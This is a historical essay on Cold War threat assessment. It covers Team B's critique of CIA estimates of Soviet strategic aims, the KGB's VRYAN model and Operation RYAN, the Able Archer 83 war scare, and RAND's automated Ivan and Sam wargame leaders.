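Missile accuracy mattered because a missile in a concrete silo is likely to survive unless a warhead lands very close. If Soviet missiles became accurate enough, a surprise attack might destroy most of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles. People who feared this called it a "window of vulnerability". The separate accuracy panel made the detailed forecasts, while Pipes's panel complained that official estimates had been too low, as they had been in the early 1970s. But Garthoff finds that Team B overestimated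 the accuracy of two new missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19.

The agencies then made the same mistake, overestimating Soviet missile accuracy until 1980 after tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than expected. In 1978 they thought Minuteman would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981. They discovered the error only in 1983, and then moved the date to the early 1990s.

Garthoff counts Team B's forecast on mobile missile defence as a miss, because he reads it as predicting a mobile system for shooting down missiles, and the Soviets never fielded one. But the panel wrote only that mobile components, combined with existing anti-aircraft missiles, "could produce" a significant defence, which no outcome could have disproved. Team B was more definite about the SS-16, an intercontinental missile that could be fired from a vehicle. The official estimators had expected this programme to stay small, while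 Team B believed it would "continue apace", but the Soviets deployed no SS-16s.

Team B was partly right about military spending. A source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported a figure twice the American estimate, and the agencies had concluded that their figures had been wrong by about that much for a decade or more. The panel also argued that the needs of the civilian economy had not restrained Soviet strategic forces and were unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. But Garthoff reports that Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending and did not speed it up again for nine years.

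The agencies were also slow to notice that Soviet military spending was growing more slowly. They put growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year until 1982, when CIA analysts found that it had averaged only about 2 per cent since 1976, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. The slowdown contradicts the panel's picture of an unrestrained buildup, though it doesn't prove that Soviet leaders wanted to help consumers.

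Team B's weakest reasoning concerned submarines. American missile submarines could retaliate even if a Soviet attack destroyed every silo, so a Soviet method of finding the submarines would have changed the balance. Soviet scientists were trying to detect submarines by means other than sound, such as magnetism or wakes. The official estimators gave them little chance of success within ten years. Team B could not point to a working system, but it found this absence "difficult to understand" after so much Soviet spending and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

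Suppose an analyst initially sees a 20 per cent chance that a secret system exists. American intelligence has a 50 per cent chance of seeing no sign of the system if it exists, and a 95 per cent chance if it does not, allowing for occasional false alarms. Finding nothing should then lower the analyst's estimate from 20 per cent to about 12. It could raise the estimate only if a country with such a system were less likely to show signs of it than a country without one. Team B had a stronger argument when it objected that the chance of Soviet success was not zero. According to Cahn, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, later found that no such technology was in sight for anyone.

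The panel also thought that civil defence could hold Soviet losses in a nuclear war to "an acceptable level". CIA studies used in the March 1980 estimate put immediate deaths at about 85 million if the Soviets had little time to prepare. Even if they filled their shelters and fully evacuated their cities, about 15 million people would die.

In every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986, the regular analysts overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. From 1978 to 1985, even their lowest warhead forecasts were too high. In 1972 they expected a new heavy bomber in 1978, but it appeared in 1988. Garthoff doubts that Team B caused these errors, since the agencies mostly changed their figures in response to new evidence. He suspects the agencies were partly overcompensating for earlier estimates that had been too low.

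### What Soviet sources added

Team B was wrong about the number of Soviet bombers, but that error is not evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. Better evidence became available after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Pavel Podvig (2008) used Soviet archival documents to reconstruct the missile programme. He found that American estimates had substantially exaggerated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and how much their silos had been strengthened. The Soviet force could not have carried out a successful first strike, and Moscow, which concentrated on retaliation, seems never to have sought one that could.

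Interviews with former Soviet officials, published in 1995 by John Hines and colleagues at the American defence contractor BDM, support the same conclusion. The Soviet high command understood how devastating a nuclear war would be, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. A 1968 Defence Ministry study had shown that Moscow could not win one even by striking first. Official ideology held that the country could survive, but no one in the leadership believed it. Pipes, by contrast, had argued in the late 1970s that Soviet leaders thought the better-prepared side could win.

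Retired officers have good reason to make themselves sound sensible, so their testimony alone would be weak evidence, but Podvig's documents support it. Together, the testimony and the documents undermine Team B's assumption that Soviet leaders believed what they told their own officials. The mock Kremlin staff that Kent described had made a similar mistake.

The Soviets could reject American ideas about deterrence without expecting to win a war. The American theory implied that a country could stop building once it had enough weapons to retaliate. Soviet planners evidently did not stop there. Team B was right to criticise the agencies for assuming that they would, but wrong to conclude that the Soviets must have been planning for victory.

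Podvig concludes, in a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat*, that the Soviet buildup came mainly from "the inertia of the military industrial complex" and the lack of any means to contain it. He does not think the programmes were benign, and he accepts that Moscow wanted an advantage or at least parity. But if arms makers kept producing largely because nobody stopped them, the number of missiles is weak evidence of what Brezhnev wanted. Team B inferred his aims from that number, while the official estimators had predicted the number from their guess at his aims, and both methods fail if no leader chose the total.

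The agencies had come close to this explanation. In 1971 their estimators thought Soviet programmes were unlikely to be "the product of a carefully thought out strategy or rationale". Team B quoted the line as an example of the estimators' blindness and mocked the idea of "pluralistic bureaucratic happenstance".

The State Department's intelligence bureau judged Soviet views on winning a nuclear war more accurately than either side did. Its dissent, included in the official 1976 estimate, argued that Soviet leaders did not regard the ability to win or survive such a war as a practical goal. The estimate's main text was more alarming, and the military agencies' dissent was more alarming still.

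The Soviet leadership did not grow confident in the early 1980s, when Team B had expected it to. In 1981 its intelligence services went on alert for an American surprise attack. When Team B's ten-year forecast period ended in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for disarmament.

### The case for the exercise

The best early defence of Team B came from inside the intelligence agencies. In February 1977, after rereading the estimates back to 1960, staff drafted an internal review, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*. They thought the panel had "asserted, not documented" its alternative view, but that its central complaint, that analysts put too little effort into understanding Soviet thinking and motives, was "close to the mark".

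The reviewers upheld the charge of mirror-imaging on missile numbers, finding that Soviet writings available in the 1960s already showed planners moving away from the American theory. They rejected the charge on anti-submarine and beam weapons, where analysts had considered the differences between the two countries and reached another conclusion. They also saw no good evidence that analysts had played down the threat to please policymakers.

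Pipes (1986) promised "the reality behind the myth" in *Team B*, an essay in Commentary magazine. The conservative blog Power Line quotes him describing a meeting at CIA headquarters in autumn 1976 that left the official analysts "badly mauled". They may well have lost the argument, but that is poor evidence about Soviet aims, because the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the agencies had sent relatively junior specialists to debate "prestigious and articulate" opponents.

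Team B still has admirers, including the National Institute for Public Policy. The institute maintains that the panel changed how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, and that mirror-imaging and similar faults still affect American assessments of adversaries. Garthoff, however, found little direct effect on the estimates. The institute may be right about mirror-imaging, but Team B's record is a poor argument for replacing mirror-imaging with a grim reading of doctrine. The extracts the institute reprinted omit the sentence in which the panel admitted how its members were selected.

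The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence mainly criticised that selection. In February 1978 it endorsed outside reviews in principle, but concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome of the objectives panel. It also criticised the panel for spending much of its effort on old estimates, when the organisers had agreed that it would write alternatives to the current one. Leaks to the press had been one-sided. The two technical panels had gone better, with give-and-take between outsiders and analysts. The committee recommended that future panels represent a broad range of views.

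In 1978 the Senate committee did not try to decide who was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. His objection was fair for the estimates of the 1960s, which the committee could have checked against later events. But most of Team B's forecasts were about years still to come, so procedure was much of what the senators could fairly judge.

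Senators Gary Hart and Daniel Patrick Moynihan also disagreed about procedure. Hart called the exercise little more than "camouflage" for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. Moynihan thought it was reasonable to choose critics to find out why earlier estimates had gone wrong. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap.

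Moynihan's argument holds for finding faults, and the internal review confirmed that Team B had found one, but it is much weaker for forecasting. If the members would have reached a grim conclusion whatever the files contained, a president could learn almost nothing about the files from their agreement. Bush could have kept the benefit of hostile critics by appointing a second panel known for a milder view, giving it the same evidence, and asking both panels for forecasts with dates and probabilities.

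## The KGB's computer model of an American first strike

While Team B was asking whether Moscow planned to fight and win a nuclear war, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was building a computer program to show when the United States might strike first. The program was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "sudden nuclear missile attack".

Most public knowledge of the program comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had earlier pressed for Team B. The US government released the review in 2015 with many passages removed.

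### From 40,000 factors to one number

In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance between the two countries without a computer. The Politburo agreed, and the program was running in 1979, according to the board. Military and economic specialists built it around about 40,000 weighted pieces of data. They reportedly chose the military, political and economic factors they thought had decided the Second World War, but the board did not know the individual items. About 200 KGB employees kept the data current, and the state planners supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

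The program reduced all this to a score for Soviet strength, with American strength set at 100. The specialists believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they would have liked 70. Below 40 they would consider it dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. Some in the KGB had hoped that technical progress would raise the score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

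The Politburo reportedly received results every month. Nearly all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that a single scientific-looking number appealed to them, but it could not tell how much the number influenced them. According to one partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would attack within weeks if its score fell below 40. In that case, the warning program itself would have caused a war, but the board found no sign that the program was tied to military plans.

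In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a study based on East European archives, Miles doubts that the system was working. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi, the East German security service, that "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Miles concludes that it was still a research project. His account and the board's may describe different systems, because the East German files mostly concern computers for sorting warning signs, while the board describes a program for comparing national strength. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the censors removed the names of the board's sources.

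### Weakness read as danger

The KGB's analysts assumed that if the United States ever gained decisive overall superiority, it might be inclined to attack. Their program calculated how far ahead the Americans were, and the analysts used this assumption, which the program did not test, to turn the result into a forecast of what the Americans would do.

Suppose the Soviet score is 60, and Soviet strength then shrinks by a tenth, perhaps after a run of bad harvests, while nothing changes in the United States. The score falls to 54. If American strength grows by a fifth instead, perhaps because of a boom in civilian electronics, the score falls to 50. Either way, the program would show the Soviet Union closer to being attacked, and that could count as evidence about Ronald Reagan's intentions even though nobody in Washington had thought about war.

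Some of the 40,000 items were political, so a more hostile president may have moved the score a little. But a single score could not distinguish between a country's possible reasons for wanting to be stronger. Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB until 1982 and then led the Soviet Union, described one such reason in July 1981. According to Miles, he told the Stasi's chief, Erich Mielke, that the Americans wanted superiority so that they could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". A president who wanted an advantage for bargaining and one who wanted it for a surprise attack would both have lowered the Soviet score.

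The historical record also counted against the premise, since the United States had been far ahead in nuclear weapons through the 1950s and had not attacked. Soviet leaders in the early 1980s were thinking of 1941, when Germany caught the country unprepared. Soviet military writers also put great value on striking first, and Moscow had used exercises as cover when it sent troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. American estimators later conceded that Soviet leaders might be projecting such habits onto Washington, which would mean that VRYAN had mirror-imaging built into its software. Unlike RAND's rule-based models of Soviet and American leaders, VRYAN apparently did not represent an American president making decisions.

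The program's estimate of Soviet weakness may well have been accurate. The board cites American simulations in which Soviet forces, after a surprise attack, could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. But the KGB misjudged what the Americans would do with their advantage. Users of an index of national AI strength would make the same error if they took a widening gap as a sign of the leading country's plans.

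### The search for signs

In May 1981 Andropov told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He made finding evidence of it the KGB's first priority, in a campaign usually called Operation RYAN. In the remark he made to Mielke two months later, he also said that the Americans were "not willing to start a war". If both records are accurate, Andropov gave his officers a grimmer picture than the one he gave an ally in private. Team B had argued that Communist rulers could not risk doing that.

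In February 1983 Moscow sent KGB posts in London and other parts of NATO a standing order to watch for preparations for a first strike. Officers had to check blood banks, likely evacuation sites, and the movements of people who would take part in a nuclear decision. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of Stasi documents with commentary by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes a list that grew to 292 indicators by 1986 and included the White House car park and the handling of important papers at the US National Archives.

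Watching for such signs is reasonable, and American intelligence kept its own list of indicators. Jones finds the full catalogue more sensible than the extracts published earlier. For instance, Soviet agents had identified the planes from which an American president would command a nuclear war.

The problem was that officers gained by reporting. According to the board, none of the political officers working on the task in London believed that an attack was near, but they sent in whatever they could find. In March 1984 the head of the London post had a subordinate report on a cruise missile exercise they had read about in a British newspaper. The report reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The same month, headquarters praised London's work and singled out a report on a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting. Two London officers had already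 complained that their own alarmist reports might be feeding Moscow's fears. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later called this a "vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment".

A long list is risky because some signs will appear even in peacetime. If each of the 292 signs had a one in ten chance of appearing in an ordinary peaceful month, officers would find about 29 of them every month. A reader who did not know that 29 was normal, or that the other 263 were missing, would find them frightening. The KGB required posts to report every two weeks even when they had found nothing, which was a partial safeguard, but London often missed the deadline.

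The reporting continued after the fear behind it had faded. In January 1985 the acting head of the London post tried to discuss the reporting requirement with a senior friend in Moscow, who answered with "a strong Russian expletive". Schaefer and colleagues found that monthly summaries continued until April 1989.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise also tested new release procedures and simulated moving forces from normal readiness to general alert. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were already very bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, in October the United States had invaded Grenada, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany.

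Soviet forces reacted more strongly than they had in earlier years. According to the board, they flew more than 36 intelligence missions, moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them, and grounded other aircraft from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep them ready for combat. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness. The board thought his advice was right but lucky, since nobody had told him what the alert might mean.

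Sources still disagree about how close this came to war. The Nation's *Standing on the Brink*, a review of a book by the British historian Taylor Downing, puts the danger higher than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. The board was more cautious. It had little doubt that the Soviets were worried, and believed that at least some units were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike, but it found it hard to gauge how deep the worry went. Fischer (1997), in a study for the CIA, also judged that Soviet fears in these years were closer to genuine than to a scare tactic.

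Miles argues there was no war scare over the exercise. East German officers knew its script in advance, including the step from conventional to nuclear war, and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, by then a member, said the exercise never came up. Miles traces most of the alarming accounts to Gordievsky. Gordievsky remembered a telegram of 8 or 9 November hinting that the countdown to an attack might have begun, but nobody has found it in the archives.

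Miles also says that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons. People who feared a hidden attack would hardly have relaxed then. This argument would be nearly decisive if the date were certain, but the board says only that the alert was over by the 11th.

Several of Miles's witnesses spoke years later, and memories of this period are not very reliable. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev said in 1991 that the leadership had not considered war imminent, but the board's report quotes him second-hand as using the word "imminent" about war in 1984. The KGB's own archives remain closed to most scholars, and no monthly RYAN report from November 1983 has come to light.

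Soviet leaders could have feared an eventual American attack without suspecting that Able Archer concealed one. They could also have suspected that it did without coming close to launching their own missiles. There is a good deal of evidence for a general fear, some for local precautions during the exercise, and almost none that anyone in the Politburo considered striking first.

### The American estimates of 1984

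American agencies first addressed the question in a Special National Intelligence Estimate in May 1984, six months after the exercise. They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". A second estimate in August repeated this almost word for word. The agencies thought the Soviet talk of war was propaganda to turn Europeans against the new missiles and Americans against Reagan.

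The estimators had a fair argument. Moscow had obvious reasons to exaggerate its fears, and it had put only selected air units on alert, which seemed too little for a country expecting a nuclear attack. But frightened leaders might also choose a limited alert, to be readier without provoking the attack they feared. The board also faulted analysts for assuming that a unit's readiness had not changed when they had no information about it. Team B had made the opposite inference when it treated missing evidence of a submarine detector as a hint that one existed.

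They also admitted in the May estimate that they knew little about how the Politburo made decisions and had not been able to examine in detail how Moscow saw recent NATO exercises. Those gaps are hard to reconcile with the word "strongly". Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found the Soviet fear difficult to believe because he knew how preposterous the idea of an American attack was, but Soviet leaders had no access to what he knew.

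In June, William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, sent Reagan a memorandum from his warning staff that took a different view. The staff pointed to the economic cost of Soviet preparations. The army had stopped lending its trucks for the harvest, which had last happened before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and a tractor factory had switched to making tanks. Casey argued that these measures, unlike speeches, were costly. That is a good reason to doubt that everything was propaganda, though costly measures can also be part of a long-planned build-up, as the estimators believed these were. Reagan called the memorandum "really scary", but the official estimate did not change.

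Gordievsky escaped to Britain in 1985 and gave a fuller account. By 1988 the agencies accepted that VRYAN had grown out of real concern among Soviet leaders, but they put this in a tightly restricted annex, and a much more widely read estimate that December still repeated the old doubts. Perroots complained in a letter as he retired in January 1989. The board then reviewed hundreds of documents, interviewed more than 75 people, and called the 1984 estimates overconfident.

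Miles thinks the estimators were right about imminent war. They may have been both right and overconfident. If the evidence supports 80 per cent and a forecaster says 99, the forecast will usually come true, but the forecaster will still have misled the reader about the risk.

### Pricing the mistake

The board did not want another Team B, and wrote that an estimate should not come from a "governmental debating society". It proposed what it called comparative risk assessment. Analysts would set out each major interpretation of the evidence in full, give it a rough probability, and then estimate the harm to the United States of rejecting it if it was true.

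For 1984 the board suggested three interpretations. It attached no numbers, so the ones below are invented, with costs in arbitrary units:

| Interpretation | Probability | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow is feigning fear to stop the new missiles | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Kremlin factions are exaggerating the threat for domestic reasons | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Soviet leaders really fear a first strike | 20% | 200 | 40 |

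An American government that mistook feigned fear for real fear might make a needless concession, but one that dismissed real fear might hold a provocative exercise at the worst moment, with some chance of nuclear war. In this example, real fear is the least likely interpretation but accounts for 40 of the 48 points of expected harm. An analyst who had to name one interpretation should still say that Moscow was pretending, but a president who heard only that answer would not learn where most of the danger lay.

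A government can also use these numbers to choose a response. Suppose that giving Moscow more notice of exercises means a loss of 2 units but would halve the loss of 200 if the fear is real. At a probability of 20 per cent, the expected saving is 20 per cent of 100 units, or 20, and giving notice would be worthwhile at any probability above 2 per cent. Cancelling the new missiles might reduce the danger by as much, but it would mean a loss of 30 units and so be worthwhile only if the probability was above 30 per cent. A government could therefore take Soviet fear seriously without giving Moscow what its propaganda demanded.

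Washington may have taken a simple precaution of this kind in 1983. According to Miles, the National Security Council kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of Able Archer to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. But McFarlane told the board he could not remember hearing about the exercise.

The board also wanted each estimate to list future events that would change the odds. If the agencies had named a few in May 1984, such as a wider alert or the army sending its trucks back to the harvest, readers could have checked the judgement as the year went on.

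The method's weak point is the cost column, which largely determines the result and for which nobody has good data. If the cost of wrongly dismissing real fear is set at 20 units instead of 200, giving extra notice of exercises is worthwhile only when the probability that the fear is real is above 20 per cent. An official who wants a particular policy can always raise the cost figure by imagining a worse catastrophe. Still, the probability and the cost are in separate columns, so a reader can challenge either one.

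The board's formula also needs a figure for the loss from the opposite mistake, accepting a false interpretation, because leaving it out can make striking first look better than waiting. If a KGB analyst sees a 2 per cent chance that the Americans are about to attack, and puts the loss from waiting for a real attack at 1,000 units, the expected loss from waiting is 20. If the loss from striking a country that had no plans to attack is 800, the 98 per cent chance of doing so makes the expected loss from striking at least 784.

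## RAND's automated Soviet and American leaders

While the KGB was building VRYAN to measure national strength, RAND's Strategy Assessment Center was developing an automated wargame in which programs made the decisions of national leaders. One program, Ivan, chose war plans for the Soviet Union, and another, Sam, chose them for the United States.

### Why the Pentagon wanted an automated enemy

The work grew out of a Defense Department initiative of about 1979. The interest in wargames came largely from Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's Director of Net Assessment, whose office compared American and Soviet military strength. His office and the Defense Nuclear Agency paid for the research, according to *The Mark II Red and Blue Agent Control Systems* (Jones, LaCasse and LaCasse, 1983).

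Wargames made players think about allies, politics and escalation, which most calculations of nuclear exchanges left out. But the games were slow and expensive, and a single one proved little. The center's director, Paul Davis, explained in *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (1984) that nobody could say how a game would have gone with a different person playing the Soviet leader. If programs replaced the players, an analyst could run the same war many times and change one thing at a time.

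The Pentagon wanted to know which American forces and strategies would hold up across a wide range of wars. Ivan was meant to supply plausible Soviet moves for that test, which is easier than predicting what Moscow would do. In *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (1986), Davis, Bankes and Kahan also hoped that Ivan could stand in for human red teams, because too few Soviet specialists were available to play them.

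RAND demonstrated a first version in January 1981. An operator described a crisis using 15 features, such as where the fighting was and how far it had escalated. The program then found the most similar crisis in a stored list of several hundred and took the action listed for it. It made plausible decisions quickly, but Davis considered it essentially a black box.

### Building an Ivan

Later versions had a character. Kahan, Schwabe and Davis (1985), in *Characterizing the Temperaments of Red and Blue Agents*, used the word "temperament" for a leadership's general outlook on whether and how to wage war. They divided it into four themes and 22 attributes, and the analyst gave each attribute one value from a fixed list. These are examples from each theme:

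| Theme | Example of an attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic orientation | Expansionism | Status quo, conservative, opportunistic, adventurous |
| Warfighting style | Willingness to take risks | Risk-taking, pragmatic, risk-averse |
| Flexibility | Readiness to change its view of the opponent | Rigid, conservative, Bayesian, ahistorical |
| Perception | The opponent's supposed willingness to take risks | Risk-taking, pragmatic, risk-averse |

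A "Bayesian" leadership adjusts its view of the opponent gradually as evidence comes in, while an "ahistorical" one looks only at the opponent's latest move. The perception theme gives Ivan its own view of Sam, which can be wrong. Under extreme stress, such as imminent damage to the homeland, most versions would switch to a worst-case view of the enemy, even if they had been flexible before.

Analysts began with a short essay describing the leadership they had in mind. Davis and colleagues published one for a version of the Soviet leadership called Ivan K. This leadership was somewhat aggressive and contemptuous of the United States, but strongly averse to nuclear war. It would take Iran if it saw an opportunity, but had no intention of starting a war in Europe. If it came to believe that the West was trying to dissolve the Soviet empire, it might escalate, even to general nuclear war.

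The essay resembles a persona prompt, but it was never input to the computer. Analysts turned it into a list of attributes, sketched the choices Ivan K would expect to face, and then wrote the if-then rules that ran in the game. In 1986 the attributes still only helped analysts write those rules.

During a game, the program summarized how the war was going, how it would probably go, and what could go wrong. It then chose a plan and tested it in a "look-ahead", a simulation of the war against its own model of the opponent. One set of rules covered the situation after a limited, demonstrative use of nuclear weapons in Europe. If this Ivan had met its goals, it would end the war. If it was making progress at low risk, it would first test plans that kept nuclear use at that level, and consider general use of tactical nuclear weapons only if those plans failed.

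### When a commitment meets a ban on first use

Two attributes can call for opposite actions. In an example from Kahan and colleagues, a leadership has promised to defend a territory, with nuclear weapons if necessary, but also has a policy of never using them first. An enemy then severely threatens the territory.

The analyst settled such conflicts by giving each attribute in the first two themes a priority from 1 (easily overridden) to 5 (inflexible). The program tests a war plan that uses nuclear weapons if the commitment has the higher priority, but first tries every feasible conventional plan if the ban does.

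The designers also wrote rules for close calls. Applying those rules to this example, with priorities chosen for illustration, gives:

| Priority of the commitment | Priority of the ban | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | The commitment wins because the gap is two or more, and the program tests a nuclear plan |
| 4 | 3 | The gap is only one, so the program may depart one step from its stated policy |
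| 4 | 4 | The attribute that calls for inaction wins, so there is no first use |

In the second case, the result depends on which policy is one step away in the designers' ranking, which runs from "never use" to treating nuclear weapons like any others. One version of no first use allows any degree of nuclear force once the enemy has used nuclear weapons. The next step is pre-emption, so this leadership could strike first if it thought a nuclear attack was coming. A stricter version allows only a response in kind, and one step from it is still a form of no first use.

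Whether the program uses nuclear weapons can therefore depend on a single number. Moscow's stated pledge not to use them first was some evidence of its policy, but not of how Soviet leaders would rank that pledge against the loss of an ally. The analyst had to guess, though a colleague who disagreed could change the 3 to a 5 and rerun the simulated war.

### Several Ivans instead of one

RAND built alternative versions of each leadership because nobody knew the right settings. Jones and colleagues thought their Ivan 2, an opportunist wary of risk, might be close to a best estimate of the Soviet leadership. Ivan 1 was more adventurous and more contemptuous of the United States, and they described it as a plausible bad case but not the worst. Of the two American versions, Sam 1 generally reacted faster and more decisively than Sam 2.

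Pairing different versions of Ivan and Sam showed how a misjudgement could lead to war. In an example from Jones and colleagues, Ivan 1 faces Sam 1 but assumes its opponent is the milder Sam 2. Ivan's look-ahead goes well, so it invades, but the real result is quite different. Kahan and colleagues pointed out that a leadership prepared to pre-empt might start a nuclear war because it wrongly believed its opponent was also prepared to pre-empt.

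The Cuba estimators in 1962 and Team B in 1976 each relied on one image of the Soviet leadership. With two Ivans, a planner can ask whether a strategy works against both. Suppose a small American force in Iran would stop only Ivan 2, while a large force would stop either. The planner can see what the large force would add without knowing which Ivan is more accurate. To decide whether it is worth the money, the planner must still judge how likely the Soviet leadership is to resemble Ivan 1.

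Writing the models down also exposed disagreements among specialists. One reviewer dismissed Ivan K as "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any Soviet leadership that Americans would meet in a crisis, while others found it very realistic. Davis and colleagues concluded that "there are no experts in this domain, only specialists with varied opinions".

Competing models can still share a mistake. Most of the prototype work assumed that war would begin with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, and every Sam was content with the status quo. Davis and colleagues noted that Soviet writers used similar scenarios in which the United States was the aggressor. Because RAND's analysts assumed an invasion at the start, building more Ivans for these scenarios could not show how likely one was.

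The models also left out peacetime decisions, such as how many missiles to build, and nearly all the kinds of crisis that had occurred since 1945. The designers accepted that personal and short-term political pressures could dominate in ordinary crises. These omissions seriously limit the method's use for AI, because decisions to speed up a programme or restrict exports are mostly made in peacetime.

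### How the designers checked their work

Kahan and colleagues proposed two checks. In the first, which they called "backtranslation", a specialist would receive only the list of attributes and describe the leadership it implied. The designers would then compare this description with the one they had used to make the list. In the second, the analyst who had created an agent would watch it play a standard game and judge whether it behaved as intended.

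Both checks help catch errors in translation, but neither compares the program's output with real Soviet decisions. If the original specialist misunderstood Moscow, an Ivan that reproduced the misunderstanding perfectly would pass both.

An earlier plan, Steeb and Gillogly's *Design for an Advanced Red Agent for the Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (1983), was more ambitious. They did not expect to simulate the Politburo precisely, but they wanted Ivan's choices to match those of Soviet strategists in past conflicts such as Hungary in 1956. Even this would have been a weak test, because the builders knew what the Soviets had done in Hungary. Kahan and colleagues used the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to illustrate what "opportunistic" meant, so an opportunistic Ivan that invaded Afghanistan would only have reproduced an example used to build it.

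By 1986 the designers had settled on other standards. They asked whether the models usually played as well as experienced human teams, included the factors that senior officials thought important, and helped analysts see where they disagreed. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that these standards did not test the models' validity against hard data. The omission was understandable, since there had been very few superpower crises and no superpower wars.

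Kahan and colleagues, who designed the automated leaders, wrote, "We do not claim that the results can be reliably predictive," even if the picture of the leadership was correct. They acknowledged that something as trivial as a leader's lack of sleep might matter as much as any attribute.

They did make one forecast, in a footnote. The least expansionist setting, "status quo", described a power that would not give up territory or influence unless keeping it became unbearable. They noted that Britain had arguably chosen to shrink its empire after the Second World War, but judged that neither superpower was likely to do so in the foreseeable lifetime of that version of the system. Analysts therefore had no setting for a Soviet leadership that wanted a smaller empire, and four years later Moscow let its East European allies go.

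### What became of the system

Davis looked back on the project in a 2002 paper, reprinted in Kulick and Davis's *Modeling Adversaries and Related Cognitive Biases*. By 1988 the system worked, but it had grown to about a million lines of code and overwhelmed most people who tried to use it. Only a few people at RAND, and almost nobody elsewhere, ran the whole system. Most studies used only the simulation of combat and troop transport, usually with human teams rather than Ivan and Sam.

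Support for the system fell quickly when the Cold War ended. The combat simulation survived as the Joint Integrated Contingency Model, but the automated leaders "slipped into history". Davis thought they were too complex, and had cost far too much to build and maintain, for the insight they gave. The system's decline is therefore not evidence that its forecasts were wrong. He also wrote that human wargames had consistently been better than elaborate simulations, except for calculations such as those in logistics, because people can bring in the right knowledge even when a problem requires new thinking.

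### Two models of Saddam Hussein

Davis and his colleague John Arquilla kept the idea of rival models but did not run them on a computer. They described each version of a leader in a few diagrams and tables that officials could discuss in a meeting. In *Thinking About Opponent Behavior in Crisis and Conflict* (1991), they recommended using at least two models of the opponent throughout analysis and decision-making. They considered the usual remedy, a devil's advocate, often ineffective. A group can listen politely to a dissenter and then return to its favourite theory, but this is harder when it must assess every option under both models.

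The main case was Saddam Hussein in the summer of 1990, when Iraq was short of money and threatening Kuwait. Model 1, the American intelligence agencies' best estimate, portrayed him as a pragmatic and cautious man who wanted higher oil prices and debt relief. Model 2 gave him the same money troubles, but in it he blamed them on a conspiracy between the United States and the Gulf states and was willing to take risks to become a great man of history. *Decision Modeling as an Aid to Strategic Planning and Crisis Action* (Davis, 1997) reports that the Saddam of Model 1 would have rated the conquest of Kuwait "very bad" and the Saddam of Model 2 "very good".

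Davis gave a simple formula for such ratings. The leader judges an option's likely outcome (L), most favourable outcome (M) and worst outcome (W), each on a scale from −2 for "very bad" to +2 for "very good". The weights a, b and c show how much each one matters to him:

N = (aL + bM + cW) / (a + b + c)

The result, N, is his overall rating, rounded to the nearest whole number. Suppose two leaders agree that the likely outcome of an invasion is good (+1), the best is very good (+2) and the worst is very bad (−2). A cautious leader who gives these outcomes weights of 1, 1 and 3 gets −0.6, which rounds to "bad", and decides against invading. A risk-taker who gives them weights of 1, 3 and 1 gets +1, or "good", and invades.

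Davis and Arquilla expected leaders to take more risks as they became unhappier with their situation. They took this idea from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. In their Model 2, Saddam also saw less danger than an American would. He doubted that the United States would defend Kuwait itself. He thought the Saudis probably would not admit American troops and would tire of them if they did, and that sanctions would last only about six months. Davis acknowledged that nobody knew whether Saddam had really reasoned this way.

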